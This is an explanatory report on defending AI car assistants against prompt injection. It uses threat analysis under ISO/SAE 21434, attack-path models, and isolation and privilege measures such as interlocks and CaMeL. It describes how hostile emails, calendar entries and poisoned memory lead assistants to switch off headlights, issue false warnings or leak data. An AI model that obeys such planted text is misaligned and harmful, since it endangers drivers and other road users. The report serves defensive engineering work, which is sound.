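CAR-bench includes a calendar and a list of contacts, but nobody wrote the entries to mislead the assistant, so even a perfect score would not show that an assistant can resist malicious invitations like those in the Gemini study. Consistent results across the three runs don't guarantee safety either, since a model could follow instructions in a stranger's text every time.

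Tests without an attacker can still uncover weaknesses that an attacker could use. If a model tends to complete requests even when doing so breaks its rules, it may do the same with a stranger's request that it mistakes for the driver's. OpenEMMA's trouble with cabin chatter suggests that it could not keep its task separate from other text in the prompt. A carmaker could find and correct such faults before anyone tries to exploit them, but would still need to have people attack the corrected system.

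### From the laboratory to the road

Each experiment began with the sign already in view, the text already in the prompt or the altered audio already delivered to the model. The success rates don't account for how often an attacker could get that far, so none of them is the chance that an attack on a production car would work.

The experiments also leave out the fixed rules and other safeguards that surround a model in a production car. Burbano and colleagues measured the model's decisions, but a separate radar-based emergency-braking system could stop a car whatever the model decides.

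Another limitation is that *RoboDriveVLM* and Long and Li's study used recorded scenes, so the car never followed the path that the system had planned. The tests may overstate the danger, because the car could not correct itself a moment later and other drivers could not get out of its way. They may also understate it, because one bad decision could not put the car in a worse position for the next one.

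Several of the models are also old. AgentDriver's agents were versions of GPT-3.5, and the sign experiments used GPT-4o. Newer models may be better trained to resist such attacks, but they also read signs better, and the comparison between GPT-4o and InternVL suggests that this could make them easier to mislead. The experiments would have to be repeated on newer models to find out which effect is stronger.

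A determined attacker might also exceed the published success rates by searching for longer. Burbano and colleagues kept their search for effective signs short to save on computing, and said that a longer one could have raised the success rate.

A useful estimate of the risk in a particular car would require testing the language model and software version that car uses, with its fixed rules switched on and input coming through its own microphones and cameras. Carmakers are best placed to run that test because outside researchers rarely know an assistant's standing instructions or which rules will block its requests.

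## How threat analysis changes when the input is language

Car engineers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to estimate the risk of an attack before anyone has carried it out. The standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets out the methods. Its use is voluntary, but UN rules make a risk assessment of the vehicle a condition of type approval, which many countries require before a model goes on sale. Engineers developed TARA for systems with fixed, well-defined interfaces, and parts of it work poorly when the attack may be a single sentence.

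### The steps of a TARA

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's headlamp example. The example begins with an asset, which is anything that has value or contributes to value. Here the asset is the message that switches the headlamps on or off, and engineers want to protect its integrity so that nobody can forge or alter it.

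The damage scenario describes the harm to a road user if that protection fails. In the example, the headlamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a narrow object such as a tree. The threat scenario gives the cause, a forged signal to turn the lamps off. An attack path is the series of actions that would make the threat scenario happen. Here, the attacker compromises the navigation computer over Bluetooth, and the gateway passes its false signals on to the headlamp system.

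Engineers then rate the impact of the damage from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They separately rate the feasibility of the attack path, meaning how easy it would be to carry out. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

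| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The headlamp attack has severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4. The last step is treatment, where the maker can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it.

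The damage in this example resembles the Lynk & Co Z20 crash. A TARA describes damage separately from its cause, so the impact would be just as severe if a prompt injection turned off the lights.

### Rating a false engine warning

In one example from the BMW and Munich study, an outside agent passes the assistant a false warning of imminent engine failure. Suppose an engineer assessing this threat assumes a limited outcome, in which the frightened driver brakes hard and stops at the side of the road.

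The asset is the integrity of what the assistant tells the driver about the car. The engineer can rate the impact using the standard's criteria, which *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, summarises. Hard braking could cause light or moderate injuries, which makes the safety impact moderate. The operational impact is also moderate, because the driver can no longer rely on the assistant, and the criteria give that rating to a partial loss of function. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) likewise rates reduced infotainment functions as moderate. The warning reveals no personal data, so the privacy impact is negligible. A call to a breakdown service would cost the driver money, but probably not enough to raise the overall rating above moderate.

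The standard gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The simplest considers only how close the attacker must be, so attacks over a network rate high and those that require physical access rate very low. Another uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general method for scoring software flaws. The third adds up points for what the attack requires. The ranges below come from Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, and the assumptions are the engineer's.

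| Factor | Range of points | Assumption for the false warning | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate, since the assistant must be in contact with the agent | 4 |
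| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) | An ordinary computer | 0 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. This attack scores 11, so its feasibility is high and its risk value is 3. The maker could reduce the risk by checking any statement about the engine against the car's own diagnostics before the assistant says it. The maker could also avoid this route by not connecting the assistant to outside agents.

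The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the driver stops in a motorway lane and another car hits them at speed, the impact rating becomes severe and the risk value rises to 5. If an expert needs six months to find wording that works, the attack scores 30 points and the risk of the limited outcome falls to 1. Accident research can help the engineer judge how drivers react to a warning, but the engineer has no comparable record of how long it takes to mislead a particular assistant.

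### Harms to people as the assets

Stappen and colleagues published a threat model in February 2026 because they thought existing lists of AI threats mixed up what an attacker harms with how the attack works. They examined ten categories from OWASP, a software security organisation, and found that seven were methods, two were consequences and one combined both. "Memory poisoning", for example, means planting hostile text in an assistant's long-term memory. An engineer can't tell from the term whether to expect a leaked location, a frightened driver or biased advice.

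A TARA already separates these questions. Stappen and colleagues keep that separation but define the assets as human interests rather than components or messages. Their seven asset categories for the driver and passengers draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| What the model protects | The paper's example of harm |
|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant overwhelms the driver with questions on a highway |
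| Mental and emotional well-being | A false engine warning frightens the driver |
| Privacy and personal data | An outsider obtains the car's location |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | The assistant recommends unsafe routes or favours certain products |
| Material and economic resources | Heating or air conditioning drains the battery |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant mentions a psychiatric appointment in front of colleagues |
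| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks the driver's family for money in the driver's name |

The threat model also covers other road users, the companies that provide the system, and people an attacker could reach through the driver's accounts. It focuses on the driver and passengers because harm can spread from them to the others, for example when a distracted driver hits a pedestrian.

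This list can reveal harms that the standard's criteria miss. If the false warning frightens the driver but nobody is hurt, the safety impact counts as negligible, because those criteria mention only injuries. *SoK* notes that the standard allows additional impact categories, so a maker could add one for such harms.

Human interests are harder to turn into engineering requirements, however. A carmaker can require a supplier to prevent forged headlamp messages, but "protect the driver's dignity" is not a useful specification on its own. Someone still has to work out which component could embarrass the driver and what that component must not do.

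### How the text arrives and what makes the assistant read it

The second half of the model concerns attack paths. Stappen and colleagues represent the system as a network of actors and data stores, such as a calendar or the assistant's memory. Actors, including the driver, the assistant and outside agents, can read from or write to a store, and start or reply in a conversation.

A "poison path" is the route hostile text takes towards its victim. A "trigger path" is whatever causes the assistant to read the text or open the conversation through which it arrives. In EchoLeak, the poison was an email to an employee, and the trigger was the employee's later question to Copilot on a related subject. The paper's other real case is CurXecute, a flaw in the code editor Cursor. The hostile text was in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and had no effect until a user asked the editor's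 agent to do something involving that channel.

The distinction gives the maker two ways to defend the assistant. The maker can keep strangers' text out of the data stores that the assistant searches, or limit what triggers those searches.

Stappen and colleagues built a free tool that looks for attack paths in a diagram of the system and ranks them by cost. The cost of each step is the sum of three parts:

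- delivering the hostile text
- opening a conversation, if the text has to arrive as a reply
- getting the recipient to read it, if it's waiting in a store

The second part is zero when a conversation is already open. In EchoLeak, the attacker could simply send an email, so only the first and third parts mattered.

A trigger can require a small attack of its own, because the attacker may first have to persuade the assistant to open a conversation or look in a store. The tool therefore searches separately for the shortest way to set off each trigger and adds the effort required to that of the step. In the paper's example of a lasting attack, the attacker first gets the assistant to save hostile text in its own memory, and later gets it to read that memory. The total effort includes both stages.

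### What the cost leaves out

The tool ranks attacks by how many actions they need, not by how likely each action is to work. Stappen and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every connection as equally exploitable, although the difficulty of prompt injection varies with the target's defences. The tool would therefore treat an assistant that almost always ignores instructions in email the same as one that usually obeys them. A short path may also be harder in practice than a long one, so an engineer can't convert the tool's ranking directly into a feasibility rating.

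The model also assumes a fixed set of components, so it doesn't cover an assistant that finds new outside agents while the car is in use. The paper is unclear about whether the tool covers automatic reading. It gives checking for new email as an example of monitoring the tool can represent, but later lists periodic email checks among the situations the tool excludes. Carmakers would need to resolve this contradiction before applying the tool to an assistant that searches an inbox on its own.

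Stappen and colleagues leave validation on production systems to future work, so it is unknown whether the tool finds dangerous paths that an experienced engineer would miss. For now, it mainly helps a team list possible harms and paths, which are the earlier steps of a TARA.

### Why feasibility is hard to rate for a sentence

The points system is based on the assumption that a harder attack needs more time, skill, inside knowledge, access or equipment. Sending a hostile email takes very little of any of these. In the calendar-invitation study, Nassi and colleagues added a factor for what the victim has to do, and almost every attack was still rated very likely. If nearly all prompt injections receive the top rating, the rating no longer helps engineers decide which to address first.

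Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) found a similar problem in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They had three language models score 56 attacks on language models using four established systems, including CVSS, and the scores varied little between attacks. However, the researchers averaged and rounded the scores, which would itself hide some differences. The study supports the concern but does not measure how car engineers would rate the same attacks.

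Time is the most troublesome factor because an attacker may spend months finding a sentence that gets past a particular assistant's defences, but anyone can then copy it in seconds. Breier and Hou describe the same problem with attacks on car hardware. One method uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a chip's software check. It scores 27 points for the first attacker, which is very low feasibility, but 11 points, which is high feasibility, for someone who follows the published method on their own unit. Smart card evaluators rate finding an attack separately from repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

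The factors also take little account of chance. A forged headlamp signal normally has the same effect every time, whereas a model may ignore a hostile message once and follow it the next time. A software update can make the assistant easier or harder to mislead, even if the attacker's equipment and skill stay the same.

Engineers already disagree about attack feasibility even when no language model is involved. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that the points system gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. When Marques and colleagues rated the standard's headlamp attack by their own method, they got a risk value of 3 instead of 4. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, studied machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles and concluded that describing an attacker's effort takes four separate values rather than one.

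### Rating impact and reach instead

A carmaker can still rate the impact of a successful attack. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which describes a tool that produces these assessments, treats impact as independent of the particular product. An engineer who knows that the assistant can switch off the headlights can rate the severity of a night-time collision without knowing which words would cause it.

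Even if the engineer gives every attack through untrusted text a high feasibility rating, the standard's matrix still ranks the attacks by harm. Moderate harm gets a risk value of 3, major harm 4 and severe harm 5. The maker can then deal with the functions that could kill someone before those that could annoy the driver.

A carmaker also knows whose text its assistant can read and which functions it can operate, because these are part of the car's design. The standard already accounts for some of this information. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, explains that a maker decides how rigorous its security work should be from a threat's impact and its attack vector, which is how remote the attacker can be. Neither factor depends on how long an attacker takes to write a persuasive message.

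Reach should also include how many cars one attack could affect. The standard's safety criteria describe injuries and its operational criteria describe a vehicle's functions, so the impact rating does not rise if the same message works on a million cars. In their method for hardware attacks, Breier and Hou therefore record separately whether a result affects only one unit or extends to others. The same distinction would be useful for assistants, since many cars may run the same model with the same instructions.

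However, a fixed high rating gives a maker no credit for better defences. A well-protected assistant would look as risky as an unprotected one with the same functions, even though filters and training can stop many attacks. Breier and Hou offer a compromise for hardware that could also work for assistants. They give a component credit for resisting an attack only when there is evidence, and a description of its design doesn't count. For the most serious risks, they require tests on hardware and software representative of the production version.

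Tests of an assistant would have to include attackers who adapt to its defences, and the maker would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed. The maker can instead lower the risk rating by removing the assistant's headlight function or stopping it from reading strangers' messages, without estimating how well the model resists persuasion.

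## Which isolation methods carry over

Several of the barriers that car engineers designed to contain faulty parts and hackers still work when a language model mistakes a stranger's email for an order. Limits on which actions can reach a control unit carry over because they apply regardless of the reason for a request. Checking who sent the request helps much less, because it really does come from the assistant.

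Nearly all the evidence on these barriers comes from conventional hacking. That is a harsher test than prompt injection, because a hacker can attack the barrier itself, for example by replacing the gateway's software. A barrier that hackers have broken may therefore still hold against prompt injection.

### Separate internal networks

The simplest barrier is to have no route from the head unit to the steering, so that no tool call can turn the wheel, whatever text the model receives. NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends limiting connections between control units that have wireless links and the systems that brake, steer and power the car. It also suggests giving critical sensors their own dedicated links, so that a device on a shared bus cannot imitate their signals.

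Many cars lack full separation, as the Jeep hack and the Shanghai Jiao Tong study showed. An assistant makes separation harder because every function it operates needs a path to the hardware. A carmaker can cut the assistant off from the brakes, but not from the heater if drivers are to control it by voice. Separation therefore works best for functions that nobody needs to reach from the cabin software. Waymo's driving system is a good candidate for separation, and Google says Gemini runs independently of it.

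### Gateway filtering

Where networks have to connect, a gateway can hold a list of permitted messages and drop all others. NHTSA recommends strict lists of this kind. If the list contains no message for switching off the headlights, the gateway drops any such request from the head unit, whether a stranger's text, a software error or the driver's own words led to it.

However, the filter can't distinguish between requests that produce the same message. *SECV* (Kayondo, You and colleagues, 2026) explains that older gateways could match each type of message to one simple control unit with a fixed job. A modern head unit runs many apps, and the gateway has no information about which app sent a message or why. If drivers can switch off the headlights from the central screen, the gateway has to pass the message that does this, so it will also pass that message when the assistant causes it.

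Kayondo and colleagues reviewed five sets of attacks on production cars between 2015 and 2024, covering a Jeep, a BMW, a Mercedes-Benz and two Tesla models. In every case, the attackers first took over the computer that handles outside connections and then got past the gateway's filtering. On the BMW, they sent messages that exploited gaps in the filter. On the Mercedes-Benz, they impersonated trusted software. In some of the Tesla attacks, they reached safety-critical control units without changing the gateway's software.

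The review covers successful attacks, so it can't show how often filters work. It does show that a gateway is a poor last defence against an attacker who runs their own code on the head unit. A deceived assistant, by contrast, normally can't change the gateway's rules.

### Separate processors and virtual machines

A head unit usually runs its apps on one chip and connects to the CAN bus through a second. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in the Mazda In-Vehicle Infotainment (IVI) System* (2024) describes this arrangement. The Jeep had a similar split, which failed when the researchers replaced the second chip's software. The second chip helps protect against a deceived assistant if it accepts only a short list of requests from the first.

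Instead of adding chips, a vehicle maker can divide one computer into virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own operating system and share of memory, and prevents it from reading or changing another virtual machine's memory. According to *Toward Automated Hypervisor Scenario Generation Based on VM Workload Profiling* (2025), cockpit computers commonly run time-critical control tasks in one virtual machine and infotainment in another.

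*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* lists seven hypervisors for cars. All seven hold the highest rating under the industry's functional safety standard, which mainly concerns malfunctions. Only PikeOS also has a rating under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. A safety rating alone is weak evidence that a hypervisor will resist an attacker, though the other six aren't necessarily insecure.

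In *Harness*, Gong, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a hypervisor to protect vehicle controls even when an attacker has taken over all of Android Automotive. Their system puts the few apps and services that may operate the car into a protected group. The hypervisor isolates the group's memory, and encrypted channels connect the group to the control units. Software outside the group can't call the protected functions.

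The researchers tried several simulated attacks on a prototype, which blocked them all. They also examined 26 published flaws in infotainment systems and concluded that, with their design, none would have let an attacker control the car. The overhead was modest, with a standard speed test running 3% to 6% slower, memory use rising by less than 4%, and vehicle commands taking 22% longer on average. The tests ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, rather than in a car.

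Gong and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks on AI models such as voice assistants, and their design shows why such attacks are a separate problem. The hypervisor can't determine whether the assistant belongs in the protected group, so the maker has to decide. An assistant outside the group can't operate any protected function, but if the maker includes it, the hypervisor protects its memory and passes on its requests, including those that began with a stranger's message.

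### Authenticated messages between control units

A control unit on a CAN bus can't tell who sent a message, but manufacturers can add a way to check. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code from the contents of the message. The calculation usually includes a counter so that nobody can record the message and reuse it later. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ.

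*Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), published by the car-software standards partnership AUTOSAR, describes a widely used method that aims to ensure that data "comes from the right ECU" (electronic control unit) "and has the correct value". This would defeat an outsider who connects a device to the car's wiring without the cryptographic key, as car thieves did in 2023.

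*SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 150 papers on CAN security and concluded that the bus is easier to secure than its reputation suggests. Most research on defences concerns forged or altered messages, and several of those defences are effective. There is a bigger gap in defences against attacks that block messages. Many of these attacks work on a wide range of cars, but only 5 of the 107 papers that contributed defences mainly address them. Replacing CAN would not solve this, because the newer buses covered in the review share most of the underlying weaknesses.

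None of this helps much against a deceived assistant. In the earlier example of a stranger's text that turns up the heating, the head unit would send the request with a correct code. Message authentication would confirm to the climate control unit that the request came from the head unit, but it would not detect that the stranger's text had prompted it.

Kayondo and colleagues propose a finer check, in which a protected part of the processor identifies the app sending each message and looks up what that app may send. If the message is on the app's list, the protected software signs it, and the gateway forwards only signed messages. In tests on automotive hardware, the check added about 6.5% overhead to sending messages and caused an extra 1.5% of them to be lost during extreme bursts of traffic.

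The design verifies that nobody has tampered with an app's software, but a deceived assistant passes this check because its software is exactly what the maker installed. The design also lists which messages each app may send, where to and how often. A maker could allow the settings screen to switch off the headlights but deny the assistant the same message, and that limit would hold even if an attacker had completely fooled the model.

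On Android Automotive, apps don't normally write to the car's network themselves. Gong and colleagues describe how an app's request goes through a shared car service and then through another layer of software that communicates with the hardware. A check at the last step could therefore identify only the shared software as the source of a request, unless the maker passed the app's identity along with it.

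### The headlight interlock as a rule

An interlock checks the state of the car rather than who sent the command. For example, a boot might open only when the car is in Park. NHTSA suggests that a car could let a diagnostic function disable an individual brake only at low speed, only for a short time, and never for all the brakes at once. Similar limits would suit an assistant. A maker could cap how far a spoken request moves the driver's seat while the car is moving, because a seat that slides fully back on a motorway could take the driver's feet off the pedals.

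The fix that Global Times reported after the Z20 crash can be written as a rule for the headlight control unit. While the car is moving, the unit would ignore any request to switch off the headlights unless it came from the manual switch.

| What happens | Car | Headlights |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant mishears a request about the reading light and asks for all lights off | Moving | Stay on |
| A stranger's email causes the assistant to ask for headlights off | Moving | Stay on |
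| Malware on the head unit sends the same request | Moving | Stay on |
| The driver uses the manual switch | Moving | Go off |
| A stranger's email causes the assistant to ask for headlights off | Stopped | Go off |

The first three requests have different causes, but the rule doesn't depend on the cause. It stops the malware only because the rule runs in the headlight control unit rather than in the voice software.

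The last row shows a permitted request that could still do harm. If the car has broken down on an unlit road, switching off its lights makes the car harder for other drivers to see. The assistant could also switch off the headlights while the car is waiting at a red light, and the driver could then pull away in the dark. The interlock wouldn't prevent this, because it refuses only requests that arrive while the car is moving.

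The maker could close the second gap by basing the rule on the car's state instead of the request. The rule would require the headlights to be on whenever the car moves in the dark, unless the driver has switched them off by hand. The lights would then come back on as the car pulled away. The broken-down car would remain a problem, because drivers also most often have a good reason to turn the lights off when the car is parked.

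### What an interlock has to know

The headlight rule relies on two facts, the car's speed and whether the request was manual. Either could be wrong.

A hacker might falsify the speed reading, as the Jeep researchers warned, but a deceived assistant normally couldn't, because drivers don't need a tool for changing it and the assistant wouldn't be given one. In this respect, an interlock is stronger against prompt injection than against conventional hacking. The designer still has to decide what happens if the speed signal is lost. For headlights, the safer choice is to assume the car is moving.

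The second fact is harder to establish in a car with few buttons. A physical stalk can have its own wire to the lighting system, but if the "manual" control is a menu on the central screen, the driver's tap and the assistant's tool call both pass through the head unit and may arrive as identical messages. CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* states that the Z20 had no physical headlight stalk, though other accounts of the crash leave this unclear. One solution is Gong and colleagues' system, in which a hypervisor confirms that a person touched the screen and that the genuine control was displayed at the time.

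For some functions, no vehicle state separates safe use from dangerous use. Polestar's 2022 service notice *Google assistant voice commands not responding* shows that drivers in the United States and Canada could use voice commands for the lane keeping aid. A driver might reasonably switch the aid off while driving through roadworks with confusing markings. An interlock that blocked the command at speed would remove most of its value, but one that allowed it would also let an assistant compromised by prompt injection switch the aid off on an open motorway.

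The notice predates Gemini's arrival in cars, and it is unclear whether Gemini can use the same commands. If it can, the gateway and the message check would offer no protection either, since the request would be an ordinary one from an authorised source. The maker would have to ask the driver to confirm the request or leave the function to a manual control.

### Central computers

Carmakers are replacing many small control units with a few powerful computers. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* compares two ways to arrange them. Separate computers for infotainment and driver assistance add weight and cost, but they make it easier to argue that a fault in one can't affect the other. A shared computer, partitioned by a hypervisor or similar software, uses resources better and is easier to maintain, but it adds new ways to fail, including virtual machine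 escapes, configuration mistakes and leaks between partitions.

Some of this sharing happens within a single chip. TechNadu's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Connected Car Modems Expose Critical Vehicle Security Risks* describes chips that combine the cellular modem with the processor that runs the apps. Researchers warned that an attacker who exploited a flaw in the modem could then control the head unit.

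A prompt injection doesn't need to escape from a virtual machine, but moving to a central computer can still increase the risk by making the assistant easier to connect to other vehicle functions. When the headlights and the assistant are on separate computers, connecting them may take a new gateway rule or even a wire, and an engineer is likely to ask why. On a central computer, the same connection may need only a software update, so it can be added without anyone deliberately deciding whether it should exist.

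The Chinese news service Internet Info Agency (2026) blamed the Z20 crash partly on the car's centralised electronics, which it said had not adequately isolated the permissions for safety-critical operations. The report gives no technical evidence for this. A central computer can also make an interlock easier to install and update, because the maker has fewer places to do so.

Carmakers have responded to the headlight problem but have said little about central computers. According to a later report from Internet Info Agency (2026), Zeekr improved how its cars interpret vague commands and began reviewing safety-related functions across its whole range. Better interpretation should reduce misunderstandings like the one in the Z20. It would not stop a model from correctly interpreting a stranger's instruction and wrongly accepting it, so the review is the more useful part of Zeekr's response.

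### Should assistants have safety functions at all?

CleanTechnica argues that the important question about the Z20 is why its assistant had access to the headlights. It proposes that regulators such as NHTSA consider "No-Go Zones", functions that an in-car AI may not operate, so that the worst result of a mistake is the wrong song or the wrong coffee shop. If a carmaker does connect a critical function, CleanTechnica wants a physical control that lets the driver override the assistant quickly.

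Others have reached similar conclusions. Experts cited by Caixin Global called for physical backups for safety-related controls after the crash. NHTSA advises manufacturers to eliminate, where possible, any function whose risk is both unavoidable and unnecessary. Unlike an interlock, a ban doesn't require anyone to foresee every state in which a request could be dangerous. Under a ban, the assistant could never switch off the broken-down car's lights.

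China has chosen a different remedy. Internet Info Agency reports that new rules require physical buttons for critical functions such as turn signals and wipers, and prohibit makers from offering gear selection only on a touchscreen. The rules guarantee the driver another way to operate these functions, but they don't stop the assistant from operating them too. A good switch in the Z20 might have let the driver restore the lights in time, but the lights would still have gone out.

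A ban would mainly hurt people who can't easily use the alternative. A driver with limited hand movement may be able to steer with adapted controls but struggle to reach a stalk or press a small button. For that driver, voice control is more than a convenience, and a physical backup may be unusable. CleanTechnica doesn't discuss these drivers, and it is unclear how many of them rely on a built-in assistant for lights or wipers.

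A narrower ban would let the assistant turn a moving car's headlights and wipers on but not off, which would preserve much of the benefit. Automatic lights and wipers already reduce how often anyone has to ask for them.

For the remaining functions, a maker could keep a small set of fixed voice commands that bypass the language model. This system would match the driver's speech against exact phrases and never read email, so a stranger's message could not trigger it. It could still mishear, or act on a passenger's voice or a recording, so it would need the same interlocks as the assistant.

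Interlocks are enough for functions like the headlights, where most of the dangerous cases occur under the same condition, which the car can measure. The case for a ban is stronger for functions like the lane keeping aid, where the car can't distinguish a sensible request from a harmful one. Even with a ban, a driver who depends on voice control should have another way to make the request, such as the fixed commands or an adapted switch.

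## Which privilege limits carry over

Least privilege is the rule that each program should have only the rights it needs for its job. It suits an assistant because a prompt injection can use only the rights the assistant already has. But the rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which has no single job. A climate app needs only the climate controls, while an assistant may need to read the driver's messages for one request and operate the windows for the next.

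A carmaker can set the assistant's rights permanently or vary them by request. Permanent limits are easier to test, but variable limits can leave the driver with more functions. With variable limits, something has to decide which rights each request needs, and that decision is unsafe if it comes from a model that has already read untrusted text.

### Android's permissions for vehicle functions

Android Automotive applies least privilege by giving only system apps permission to control functions such as climate and windows. The Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation* describes a second check, in which the software layer that communicates with the hardware verifies that the car allows the particular message. The same layer can limit how often messages go out, so that a malicious app can't flood the CAN bus. That limit would also stop a misled assistant from repeatedly opening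 and closing a window.

Permissions can also separate reading from control. Pleos, Hyundai Motor Group's in-car software platform, has separate permissions for reading the state of the doors and operating them, according to Pleos' *Permission*. An assistant with only the read permission could tell the driver that a door was unlocked but couldn't unlock one. The Android Open Source Project's *Vendor properties* describes a setting, for functions that a manufacturer adds to Android, that lets Android apps read a value but not change it.

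These checks are ordinary code, so they hold even if someone has completely misled the model. Their weakness, as in the "I'm cold" example, is that a permission covers every request an app makes.

A maker could make the permissions more effective by splitting the assistant into two apps. One would read messages and web pages but have no vehicle permissions, and the other would have the permissions but never receive the outside text. Android can distinguish between the two apps, so it would enforce the separation. The hard part is deciding what the first app may pass to the second.

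### Lists of permitted tool calls

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit the damage even if someone misleads the model. The researchers, who include staff of Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, think general-purpose assistants built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so each design gives up some abilities.

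In the simplest design, the model translates the user's words into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. This works for "I'm cold", because the model only has to pick the heater and its input contains nothing written by a stranger. But the assistant couldn't summarise a message or choose a restaurant from its reviews, because the tool's output would have to go back into the model's input. Each request must also start without the earlier conversation, since a message from two minutes ago could otherwise influence the model's choice along with the driver's words.

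A looser version lets the model choose a set of tools at the start of a request, and ordinary code then disables the rest. If the driver asked for the news, the model would lose access to every vehicle function. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can misuse tools that look harmless. In their example of a computer assistant, an attacker needs only its permission to find and move files to put private documents on a public drive. Similarly, a car assistant that may read the calendar and set a destination could send the driver to an address that a stranger chose.

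### Rights that shrink after reading a stranger's text

David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to operate the car, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's text shouldn't be allowed to operate it either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all six designs on a similar principle, that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a harmful action.

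Ordinary code can enforce this rule because it only has to record that the text came from outside, which is much easier than judging whether the text is hostile.

This limit also restricts ordinary requests. In the earlier weekend-trip example, the assistant would lose access to the climate control after reading the hotel's harmless email. It could warm the cabin first and then read the email, but it couldn't then set the destination from the email without asking. It can regain its rights only when the email's text is gone from the conversation and from any summary or long-term memory, where an attack on Gemini has already left lasting changes.

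A maker also has to decide which actions are harmful enough to withdraw from the assistant. It might still let the assistant change the radio volume and adjust the cabin temperature by a few degrees, but no longer let it operate the windows or send messages.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps more of the assistant's abilities by settling the actions before any untrusted content arrives. It builds on a design by Willison that uses two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

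1. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that sets out the tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the calls. The planning model doesn't see what they return.
3. When the program needs a detail from outside text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
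4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

An email can't add a tool call, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the email. The sender can still influence the values in an existing call. If the driver asks to navigate to the address in an email, the sender supplies the address. The tags let a policy address this risk, for example by requiring the driver to confirm any destination that came from an outside source.

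Most defences do badly against attacks that inject false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that 22% to 50% of these attacks got past each defence it tested, except CaMeL's strictest mode, which stopped them all.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs. An engineer can write a rule about the order of events, such as that no window may open before the driver has confirmed, and a model checker (software that examines every possible path through a program) looks for violations. If it finds one, the planning model receives the offending sequence and tries again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs. In a car, it would let the assistant refuse a request at the start instead of stopping halfway through.

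### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests confirmed the protection but found greater drawbacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo so that several agents shared each task, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models.

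| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks and no attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. The researchers had adapted CaMeL to their test setup, which may explain part of the loss.

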